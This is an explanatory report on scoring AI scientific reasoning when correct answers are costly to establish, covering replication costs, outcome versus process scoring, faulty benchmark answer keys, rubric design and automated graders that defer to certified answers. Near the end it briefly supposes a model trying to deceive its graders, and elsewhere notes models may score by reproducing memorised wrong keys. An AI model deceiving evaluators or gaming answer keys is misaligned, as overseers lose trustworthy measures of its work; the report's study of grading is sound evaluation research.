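# Evaluating Scientific Reasoning in AI Systems When Correct Answers Are Expensive to Establish

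## What is being graded, and why answers are expensive

Large language models, the AI systems that produce text, now help with scientific work by suggesting hypotheses, planning experiments, analysing data and writing proofs. Researchers measure how well they do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The simplest rule is to compare the model's final answer with one already on file. This works for a molar mass or an integral, but it can't be used until the answer is known, and finding out whether a drug kills a certain kind of cell may take a laboratory months. Evaluators who cannot wait have to judge the reasoning itself, and a score for reasoning is harder to interpret than a match with a known answer.

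### The parts of scientific reasoning

Scientific reasoning is whatever links a body of evidence to a conclusion. Two chemists can hold the same true belief about a compound, one after running the right experiments and the other after a lucky guess, and a grader who sees only the belief cannot tell them apart. A grader who also sees the argument can check whether its evidence is relevant, whether it considers rival explanations for the same observations, whether it proposes tests for which those explanations predict different results, whether its inferences and calculations are correct, and whether its stated confidence fits the evidence. An argument can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, as when the arithmetic is flawless but the data are irrelevant.

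*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) divided the work somewhat differently. It studied agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled each step as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, justifying a conclusion, updating a belief or committing to a hypothesis. Labelling the steps also captures their order, which matters because an agent should revise its beliefs after a contrary result, and a tidy final argument may not show whether it did.

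Relevance and confidence can be measured exactly. For *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 96,000 biological hypotheses that had already been tested directly, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, they hid the direct result and showed a model up to sixteen results from other experiments, some closely related and some hardly related at all. The model then had to state the probability that the hypothesis was true.

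Graders can use such probabilities to check *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the hypotheses to which it gives 70% turn out to be right. A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *θ*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *θ* is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The two frontier models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did not score significantly better than this. They ranked hypotheses fairly well, giving a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four, but the probabilities themselves were inaccurate, mostly too low. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the results of experiments, also measures accuracy separately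 from the ability to tell which predictions to trust.

Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model. The *weight of evidence* of a result is the change it causes in the logarithm of the odds:

*w* = log [*p*ₖ / (1 − *p*ₖ)] − log [*p*ₖ₋₁ / (1 − *p*ₖ₋₁)]

Here *p*ₖ₋₁ is the model's probability before the result and *p*ₖ is its probability after. A model that goes from 50% to 80% has moved from odds of 1 to odds of 4, a change of about 6 decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old). Going from 80% to 94% moves the odds from 4 to roughly 16, so it is about the same size of update even though the percentage changes much less. By this measure, models tended to update more than the outcomes justified.

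### Why ground truth costs so much

All of these measurements needed *ground truth*, which is the correct answer as settled by experiment, proof or the best available check. Igoe and colleagues could take theirs from existing data, but for a new question somebody has to produce it.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology gives an idea of how much time and money it can take to establish a correct answer. Between 2013 and 2020, its members tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and finished 50. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that a paper that went through the whole process took 197 weeks on average, and that the final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. Much of the time went on design, peer review and writing. The experiments themselves took 90 weeks from the start of laboratory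 work to the last data, typically for two or three experiments per paper. Although all of these experiments had been done before, none of the 193 original descriptions was complete enough to work from without asking the authors for details.

Such work is often delayed. In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, Amaral, Neves and colleagues (2019) planned to repeat between 60 and 100 biomedical experiments in three laboratories each, and expected results in 2021. The results appeared in April 2025 in a preprint, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, which reports 143 replications of 56 experiments by 56 laboratories.

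Even after years of work and heavy spending, an experiment may not give an answer. In one of the cancer experiments, the protocol required at least 80% of the cells to carry an added gene before the test could begin. The laboratory never reached that level, despite new cells and advice from the original authors, and eventually gave up, so the original claim was neither confirmed nor refuted. A completed replication that finds nothing is also ambiguous, as Errington and colleagues point out: the first result may have been a false positive, the repeat may have been flawed, or the effect may depend on an unidentified condition. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as "slow, costly, and partially informative". For anyone who needs an answer key, the partial information is the most awkward of these problems.

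Some questions have several defensible answers even when all the data are available. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), 457 analysts re-examined 100 published claims. At least five analysts worked on each claim, each with the original data and a free choice of method. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The analysts unanimously agreed with the original conclusion on only 34 of the 100 claims. Some of those who disagreed may have made mistakes, but analysts who rated their own expertise higher did not agree with the original more often. A benchmark that treated the published conclusions as correct would have marked about a quarter of the reanalyses wrong.

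Correct answers are also hard to establish in laboratory planning. In *Long-Form Tasks*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had models write instructions for jobs such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. Specialists would approach this differently depending on their experience, budget and equipment. The report estimates that writing a perfect answer would take a human expert several hours. The best test of whether such answers are useful is to give one group of people the model and another only the internet, and compare how well each does the task, which sometimes takes weeks.

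Checking a mathematical proof takes no experiments, but if the proof is written in ordinary prose, it requires readers who know the subject well enough to find a gap, and there may be few of them for research-level work.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

Problems at the other end have answers that a program can check in moments. The simplest example is a numerical problem with one correct value. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), which introduced the FrontierScience benchmark, acknowledges that short answers are easier to verify but restrict how open-ended a problem can be. Results are also easy to check in program search, where a computer runs each candidate program and scores it. Fang and colleagues credit easy checking with much of the recent progress in such fields, since it lets a system generate a great many candidates and keep the best.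 This approach has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades.

Computer-checked proofs belong here too, with one reservation. Each is written in a formal language so that a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. In 2026 OpenAI submitted a proof of this kind for the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Automatic checking settled whether the proof was valid and removed most of the labour, but specialists were still needed. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 25 November 2026) explains that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. The formal statement was at first a little too weak to establish that, so the five experts on the reviewing committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. Three weeks before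 that paper, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the formal definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use.

### Scores, rubrics and graders

A *reference answer* is the answer a benchmark treats as correct. Ideally it matches ground truth, but it may be wrong or be only one of several acceptable answers. An *outcome score* depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer, while a *process score* depends on the steps taken to reach the final answer.

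A grader needs to see the steps to give a process score. DENDRAL, a 1965 program that inferred molecular structures from mass spectra, used explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every inference. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its *reasoning trace*, the steps it writes on the way to an answer, including any calls to outside tools. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that evaluation by outcome cannot detect failures of reasoning. This is true almost by definition for any single answer, because the steps aren't scored.

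Graders usually score open-ended responses with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points attached. They judge each *criterion*, or item on the list, separately. The *rubric score* is the points awarded divided by the points available, so 6 points out of 10 give 0.6. Many benchmarks also set a *pass threshold*, the rubric score above which a response counts as a success. An *expert grader* is a person trained in the field who applies the rubric. An *automated grader* is a language model that does the same job, usually with the same rubric and at far lower cost.

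Two properties decide what any such score is worth. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent grading of the same work gives the same score. *Validity* is how far the score measures the quality it is said to measure. The petunia task shows how they differ. Pencharz and colleagues ran their automated grader ten times on each response and took the median, which smooths out random slips and so helps reliability. But when human experts regraded a small sample of the responses that the automated grader had judged workable, they marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the rubric required the response to name the piece of DNA that would carry the new gene, and the automated grader tended to let a generic description pass. A median of ten does nothing about a leniency that all ten runs share. (The models were those of 2024, so the figure says little about automated graders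 now.)

The experts' stricter marks were not necessarily valid either. The experts stuck to the rubric, and Pencharz and colleagues later wondered whether naming the DNA made the procedure more likely to work. A sound method missing from the rubric would also have scored low. The researchers also did not know whether good written instructions predict real help in the lab, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment has failed.

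### An invented example: the drug and the dye

Suppose a laboratory treats cells with a new drug and then adds a dye that living cells turn into a coloured product. The laboratory uses the strength of the colour to estimate the number of living cells. The colour is 40% weaker in the treated dishes than in the untreated ones, and the laboratory asks two models what the drug does.

Answer A is that the drug kills cells. It mentions no control experiment.

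Answer B is that the drug may kill cells or may only dim the dye. The proposed test is to mix the drug with dye that has already turned, in a dish without cells. The colour there should fall too, by something like 40%, if the drug dims the dye, and stay the same if the drug kills cells. Until someone has run this test, answer B's probability of cell death is 60%.

The worry behind B is realistic. One of the most widely used tests of this kind relies on a dye called MTT, and *Direct Chemical Interference with the MTT viability assay* (Nabua, Creelman and colleagues, 2026) lists many ways a substance can disturb it. A substance can alter the coloured product, keep it from dissolving properly or absorb light at the same wavelength. It can also slow the cells' metabolism without killing them, an explanation that B overlooks and that a strict grader might hold against it. Many official test guidelines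 require a cell-free check before anyone interprets the results. The detail about using dye that has already turned also matters. *Toxic or non-toxic*, a critical assessment of studies on graphene, faults researchers who mixed their material with fresh dye and no cells, because without cells there is little or no coloured product for the material to dim.

Months later, the laboratory uses a method that does not involve the dye and confirms that the drug kills cells. The reference answer is now "cell death", and Answer A gets full marks. The right mark for Answer B is unclear. A grader who counts any probability above 50% as a commitment will give it the same mark as A, and one who wants a plain statement will give it nothing. Neither grader's mark depends on the control experiment.

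B still does worse than A on this one question when their probabilities are scored. If A's flat claim counts as 100%, its Brier score is 0, against 0.16 for B. Had the drug only dimmed the dye, A would have scored 1 and B 0.36. If drugs that produce this kind of signal kill cells 60% of the time, A's way of answering averages 0.40 over many such cases and B's averages 0.24. But seeing that difference requires many cases, each of which takes months of laboratory work.

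## What a right-or-wrong score leaves out

An outcome score reduces a piece of work to a single mark. In the drug and dye example, Answer A got full marks without a control experiment, and the same answer would have scored just as well as a guess. To learn how often real models reach correct answers by bad reasoning, evaluators have to read the steps behind answers that were marked correct.

### Right answers with errors behind them

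In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues did this for physics, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Yeadon and colleagues kept the 99 text questions that had one exact answer and needed several steps of physical reasoning. They set aside nine for training and testing annotators and dropped eleven more that made no physical sense or had several defensible answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 once, in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions.

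Annotators recorded whether each solution's final answer was right and which numbered step, if any, was the first to make a false claim. A wrong equation counted as an error even if the model corrected it later, but abandoning an approach or leaving out a proof did not. Because annotators marked only the first false step, they did not have to decide which mistake caused a wrong answer. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade reasoning steps, uses the same rule because it is hard to say whether a step that builds on an earlier wrong result is itself wrong.

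Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after further rounds. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Before the main study, six annotators had independently labelled the same 18 solutions to test the method.

| What the annotators judged | Agreement between pairs of annotators, 18 solutions | Agreement between physicists and AI debate, main study |
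|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| Whether the reasoning contains an error | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| Which step contains the first error | 0.434 | 0.514 |

The 0.514 covers only solutions in which both sides named a step, and naming steps at random would have given 0.151. Counting annotators who were one step apart as agreeing raised the 0.434 to 0.643. People who knew the subject usually agreed that there was an error but often disagreed about where the first one occurred.

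Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no errors in the reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. So 16% of the solutions with right answers (24 of 154) contained an error that an outcome score would have missed.

Most of these errors did no harm. Eight were in approaches that the model abandoned or claims that it corrected, seven were in side remarks that the answer did not need, and seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not change the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to determine whether a mute on a violin's bridge would raise or lower a certain resonance frequency. It argued that the *amplitude* would fall and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but it does so because the mute adds mass. In the other, the model had to count the values in a certain spectrum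 that lie below 14. It wrongly assumed that the values came in identical pairs. Two of them are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

The 16% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a careful reader would find something false in a solution with a right answer, but it greatly overestimates how often the right answer was luck. It is also imprecise, because there were only 24 such cases and the lead author had settled the labels on 16 of them. The labels were also assigned with access to the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reached them.

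Most errors in responses with correct answers were minor in engineering too. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 150 problem templates, each a small program that fills in fresh numbers and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. To test the benchmark's scoring, experts labeled every step of 300 responses from five models. In the responses with correct answers, they found 178 wrong steps, of which 175 were calculation slips. Such a slip can be small enough to leave the final answer within the permitted tolerance.

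Much smaller models seem to do worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These models have fewer than 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and can run on ordinary computers. They answered arithmetic word problems, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. In Advani's example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets the correct answer, 12. It should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the two mistakes cancel out.

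The percentages depend on an automatic measure of flaws. Three language models, all now outdated, scored each step 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly wrong) or 0 (wrong), and Advani called a solution flawed if its average was below 0.8. A solution with one wrong step out of four therefore counts as flawed (0.75), but a solution with one wrong step out of six does not (0.83). The average also does not reflect whether the answer depended on the wrong step. The three graders agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they could have made the same mistakes. The study makes it likely that small models often write bad steps on the way to right answers, but it does not establish that half of those answers were luck, and it provides little evidence about frontier models.

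### Low marks for sound work

An outcome score can also give no credit to work that is mostly or entirely right. Gull and colleagues had three experts identify the most basic error in each of 137 answers that their automatic check had marked wrong. The answers came from four models of very different strength. By majority, the experts judged that 87 answers had calculation slips, where the model had set up the problem properly and chosen the right formula. Another 39 had conceptual errors, such as a wrong formula or an invented constant, and 4 had a wrong sign. The experts found no error in the other 7, either because the answer was correct or because the question allowed it.

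Whether a calculation slip deserves a zero depends on what the score is for. Anyone who wants to use the model's answer needs it to be right. But a zero for a correct derivation with a multiplication error in its last line will mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether the model understands fluid flow. For the four weakest models in the full evaluation, wrong answers still contained 46–59% of the intermediate quantities in the reference solution, while at most 17.5% would have matched by coincidence.

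Some answers lose marks only because of their form. One question asked for a signal after a processing step. The reference answer was cos(15π*n*/8), and the model wrote cos(π*n*/8), which is equal for every whole number *n*. The automatic check gave it half marks because it looked for the numbers in the reference answer. Two experts read each of 43 sampled answers that the check had marked incorrect, and they judged the answer correct in 8 of the 86 readings.

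Errors in the form of an answer matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining incorrect marks. The five best models received 126 incorrect marks between them. Of these, 38 went to answers that were within 0.2% of the target but were not rounded as the question required. Those marks are fair under the terms of the question, but they are poor evidence about engineering reasoning.

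### Wrong reference answers

The discussion so far assumes that the reference answer is right. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. The team corrected the ones it needed, so these errors don't affect its own counts, but they do affect scores based on the original answers.

If a share *ρ* of the reference answers is wrong, a model that gets every question right scores only 1 − *ρ*, which is about 84% for these physics questions. If the errors are spread evenly, a model with true accuracy *a* scores about *a*(1 − *ρ*), so the gaps between models shrink as well. A model can score higher than this if it gives the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it saw the key in training, since those answers are marked correct.

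Wrong answer keys are also a problem outside physics. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* covers a review by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. HLE's makers later checked a health-focused subset themselves and put the rate at 18%. In the original review, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. The makers also rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which favored questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that solved one correctly was marked wrong. A public search for errors did not solve the problem, although according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the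 makers removed every error that the community had correctly reported by March 2025, before they fixed the set at 2,500 questions.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole set using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by the team's own experts. The audit accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. A missing assumption or a notation error could also call for a revision, so these counts don't show that most of the answers were wrong. After the revisions, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may come from the audit's method, because using models' attempts to help find suspect questions tends to pick out those where the models disagree with the answer key.

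Errors also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes in newer benchmarks to older ones whose answers the builders had accepted as correct, and sometimes the same mistake appeared in many generated variants. Two of the sources were GSM8K, the arithmetic problems that Advani used, and MMLU-Pro, which supplied the science questions for *LSR-Ben*.

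Some questions have no single correct answer. One of the HLE questions that Yeadon and colleagues dropped was about metal fatigue and required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong however good its reasoning is.

### Where the work broke down

A developer can't learn what to fix from a mark of "wrong", even a fair one. Gull and colleagues tested several models on a set of 405 problems, and two had similar scores at their default settings, 0.81 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.85 for GPT-5.4 mini. Among the wrong answers that experts read, 29 of GPT-5.4 mini's 39 were calculation slips, while gpt-oss-20b's 40 included 18 calculation slips and 18 conceptual errors.

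The two models also responded to different remedies. When the researchers supplied the governing equations, gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.81 to 0.88, partly because it ran out of space less often, while GPT-5.4 mini did not improve. What helped GPT-5.4 mini was time to reason before answering, which took it from 0.85 to 0.97 on the full benchmark. The comparison rests on very few models, but it fits the experts' diagnosis, and nobody could have made that diagnosis from the scores. (A pass threshold discards information in the same way when it turns a rubric score into a pass or a fail.)

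Diagnosing errors is also difficult, as the low agreement on the first false step suggests. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) used a strong language model as a grader, giving it the full reasoning trace and the correct solution and asking it to identify the errors. The grader kept flagging mistakes in attempts that the reasoning model had already abandoned, as such models often do before starting again. Given a long list of error types, the grader also switched between them from one run to the next. Human experts found that the alternative labels were often equally valid, so the paper shortened the list. Agent traces, which include many tool calls, raise further difficulties.

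### Giving the grader the answer

An obvious improvement on outcome scoring is to have a grader read the reasoning alongside the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight language models as automated graders. Each grader read the physics solutions and reported whether there was an error and where it first appeared. Each did this without the reference answer, with the answer and a warning that it might be wrong, and with the answer and an assurance that it was correct. The prompt with this assurance also included a note that a correct answer can follow a false step.

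The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of faulty solutions that a grader flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The graders averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one.

The improvement in finding errors came entirely from solutions with a wrong final answer, where graders with the certified answer caught 30 percentage points more than graders without it. This may not reflect better checking of the reasoning, because a grader who sees that the final answer is wrong knows there must be a mistake somewhere and can say so without reading the solution. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, graders with the certified answer caught 8 points fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 fewer to 3 more. There is therefore no evidence that the answer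 helped on these solutions, and there were too few of them to give firm evidence that it hurt.

Graders who had the certified answer found the first false step more often, but the rate rose only from 26% of faulty solutions to 38%. They also placed a larger share of their flags after the true first error, which may mean they were working backwards from the conclusion.

To test how the answer given to graders influences them, the researchers kept the solutions the same and changed the answer they certified as correct. For 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, they certified that same wrong answer to seven of the graders. The graders flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a grader had found the exact faulty step on its own. Graders passed the solution in only 2 of these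 cases when given the true answer, but in 98, more than half, when given the false one.

The researchers also ran the swap in reverse on 50 clean solutions, certifying as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of solutions the grader flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, though the annotators had found no error there.

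More capable graders were just as vulnerable. Without an answer in the prompt, Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of the eight graders and flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers. It flagged 19% when the prompt labeled the wrong answer as correct.

A reliable certified answer is good evidence about a solution, so a grader can reasonably defer to it. But a grader that has the answer key may score well by checking either the reasoning or the conclusion, and an evaluator can tell which only by also testing the grader without the key. Wrong answers can also be certified without a researcher planting them, as the 16 faulty physics answers show. The swap result is firmer than the result on the 24 cases because it depends mainly on whether final answers were right, and the annotators rarely disagreed about that. However, the errors in the solutions were all ordinary mistakes, so the experiment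 does not measure how graders would handle a model that was trying to deceive them.

### When the outcome is enough

Despite these failures, checking the final answer is a good way to detect bad reasoning. On the 237 physics solutions, a rule that flags a solution only when its final answer is wrong catches 83 of the 107 that contain an error and passes all 130 clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is (83/107 + 1)/2, or 0.888. The graders who had the certified answer averaged 0.796, and the best grader without it reached 0.844. In the engineering study, whether the answer was right also predicted almost perfectly whether experts called the reasoning sound, with an AUROC of 0.974 (1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance). The experts judged the answers too, however, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

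Comparing answers also takes little work, whereas Yeadon and colleagues lacked the resources to have physicists read all 237 solutions. Answer comparison is more objective than grading steps, as the agreement figures show, and confident or elegant writing cannot raise the mark. Anyone who disputes a mark can check the key, which leaves less to argue about than the quality of a derivation does.

For some tasks, only the result matters. If a program search finds a better bound and a separate check confirms it, the user can rely on the bound even if the system explains its method poorly.

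The case for outcome scoring is weaker when a model can be right by luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It scores 70%, and 30 of every 70 right answers are guesses. Questions with exact answers reduce this problem, which is why Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple choice. Repetition also helps, and Gull and colleagues gave each model fifteen versions of every problem. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 99% across the eleven models, but the share of problems that a model solved in all fifteen versions ranged from 31% to 90%. This is still an outcome score, but a model is very unlikely to guess correctly on all fifteen versions.

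The case also depends on the user wanting only the answer. Gull and colleagues planted false rules in 60 correct solutions without changing any numbers. In one, the stated rule is that a channel's hydraulic radius is its wetted perimeter divided by its area, but the calculation correctly divides the area by the perimeter. The result is right for this channel, but an engineer who uses the stated rule for another channel will get the wrong answer.

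Both conditions are hard to meet when correct answers are expensive to establish. Whether a drug kills cells is close to a yes-or-no question, so a system can easily be right by luck, and there are too few results for the luck to average out. The laboratory also has to use the reasoning before it knows the answer, if only to decide which control to run next.

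## How a scoring rubric is built and totalled

A rubric lets a grader score the answers in the drug and dye example months before anyone knows whether the drug kills cells, because the grader can see whether an answer proposes a control without knowing how the control will turn out. But somebody has to decide in advance what deserves points. Rao and Callison-Burch point out in *Autorubric* (2026) that using a rubric means choosing how to word the criteria, what scale to use, and how to weight and combine the results. All of these choices can change the score.

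### Choosing qualities and writing criteria

Rubric writers start by deciding what a good response would do. For *LifeSciBench*, a benchmark of 750 life-science tasks, Liu, Ho and colleagues surveyed working scientists about their everyday work and grouped the replies into seven kinds of task, such as analysing data, designing experiments and troubleshooting. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose six qualities to assess in long reports by agents that search the web. One was coverage of points that the question does not mention but an informed reader would expect, such as a treatment's side effects.

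For the dye question, a good answer considers rival explanations, proposes a test that can separate them, predicts the results and states a suitable confidence. Each quality then has to become something a grader can check. Liu and colleagues gave their writers six principles, which apply to the dye question as follows:

- Specificity: a criterion describes a concrete property of the response. "Considers alternatives" is vague, while "says that the drug may dim the dye without killing cells" is specific.
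- Atomicity: a criterion covers a single claim, calculation, decision or constraint. "Proposes a control and predicts its result" should be two criteria, because an answer may do only the first.
- Evaluability: a grader can decide from the response alone. "Proposes a control that the laboratory can afford" fails, since the response does not contain the laboratory's budget.
- Grounding: the task, its attached files, accepted facts or expert consensus support the criterion. The cell-free control qualifies because many official test guidelines require one.
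- Non-redundancy: the same requirement does not earn points twice, unless the second criterion captures a distinct aspect of it.
- Operational usefulness: points go to responses that help with the decision at hand. A correct lecture on the chemistry of the dye does not help the laboratory choose its next experiment.

Redundancy between rubric items is hard to avoid. One LifeSciBench sample task is to judge whether a set of nerve-cell markers is suitable for imaging part of a mouse brain. A response earns 2 points for saying that the markers should not define the edges of cells, 1 for saying that they show what a cell does and not its shape, and 4 for saying that sharper images would not make them valid edge markers. Anyone who has understood the first of these statements will probably make the other two if prompted, so one insight can be worth 7 points.

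### Levels and weights

The simplest criteria are either met or not met, while others allow partial credit. FrontierScience-Research, the half of OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark that uses rubrics, includes a question about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped dye molecules. On OpenAI's sample rubric, a response gets 1 point for describing how a certain reaction builds the ring and explaining how the size of the positive ions affects it, 0.5 for mentioning the reaction without that explanation, and 0 for getting it wrong. The sample response earned a full point for explaining the limits of the older method, but half a point for its account of the molecules' magnetic signals because it did not clearly connect them to the electronic structure.

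Half marks can distinguish an answer that explains a point from one that only mentions it, but graders find them harder to apply consistently. Sharma and colleagues compared human and automated verdicts using macro F1, which averages agreement across the possible verdicts and equals 1 when every pair of verdicts matches. Agreement was 0.72–0.76 when a criterion could only be met or not met, and 0.53–0.57 when it could also be partly met. Some of that drop is expected because a third option gives graders another way to disagree. Removing partial credit lowered the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points and left their ranking unchanged.

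The range of the scale may matter too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed each time. The intraclass correlation between the average human and average model scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The differences are small, and the best scale varied with the task. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for answers to open-ended questions and on 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are. The items were not scientific and each received one overall score, so the study is not evidence against a 10-point rubric, where the total comes from separate criteria.

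Weights show how much each criterion matters. Sharma and colleagues use whole numbers from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something without which the response is fundamentally flawed, lower positive weights mark useful extras, and negative weights mark faults such as a factual error or padding. The score is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −4. A response that meets only the first criterion scores 5/8, or 0.625. If it also commits the fault, it scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

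Here is a rubric for the dye question, with a third answer added. Answer C says that the drug may kill cells or only dim the dye, gives cell death a 60% probability, and proposes repeating the experiment with more dishes.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names cell death and at least one rival explanation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Proposes a control with already-turned dye and no cells | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
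| Predicts a different test result for each explanation | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| States a confidence that fits the evidence so far | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Answer A flatly says that the drug kills cells and gets nothing, although its conclusion will turn out to be true. C is properly cautious, but its experiment cannot settle the question because both explanations predict a weaker colour again. The gap between B and C comes from the 6 points for a useful test. If the rubric's writer had given 4 points each to the rival explanations and the confidence, and 1 each to the control and the predictions, C would have scored 8.

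### Testing the rubric and setting a pass threshold

Rubric writers find out what their criteria reward by grading some responses. If the second criterion in the dye rubric had read "proposes a control without cells", an answer that repeated the graphene researchers' mistake of using fresh dye would have earned all 3 points. Grading one such answer would show the writer that the criterion has to mention dye that has already turned.

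In the UK AI Security Institute's petunia task, this kind of testing revealed a disagreement over whether a response had to name the piece of DNA that carries the new gene. Pencharz and colleagues say the writers can delete the requirement if the experts decide that the name does not matter, or state in the rubric that a generic description is wrong if it does. The team found such problems hard to foresee and could reuse little of the work from one rubric in the next.

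Testing draft material on particular models can also bias a benchmark for or against them. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried draft questions on OpenAI's internal models and dropped or rewrote those on which the models scored highly. They expect this to bias the benchmark against OpenAI's models relative to others. Changing criteria after seeing the responses that count toward the results carries a similar risk. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated laboratories, froze its rubrics before the final runs were examined.

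The last decision is the pass threshold. Pencharz and colleagues score responses from 0 to 10 by how likely the instructions are to work, and count a response as feasible at 5 or above because anything lower lacks an essential component. Their threshold therefore has a meaning, although it rests on the opinions of a few experts. Wang and colleagues asked their writers to design each problem so that 7 or 8 points out of 10 would count as a successful solution. Liu and colleagues apply a 70% threshold to every task, regardless of which points a response misses. With a threshold of 7 points, B passes the dye rubric and C fails. An answer that does everything except predict the results of its control also passes.

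### FrontierScience-Research and LifeSciBench

The two OpenAI benchmarks have almost the same pass threshold but differ a good deal in construction.

| | FrontierScience-Research | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|
| Public or reported tasks | 60 public, from over 200 written | 750 |
| Subjects | Physics, chemistry and biology, 20 tasks each | Life sciences |
| Rubrics | 10 points each | 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task |
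| Pass threshold | 7 points | 70% of the points |
| Writers | 45 doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors | 173 PhD scientists with at least two years in industry |
| Expert review | At least two reviews, then a final review of the whole set | At least two rounds, then ratings by 453 other experts |
| Best pass rate at release | 25% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5) | 36.1% (GPT-Rosalind) |
| Figures on grader validation | None | None |

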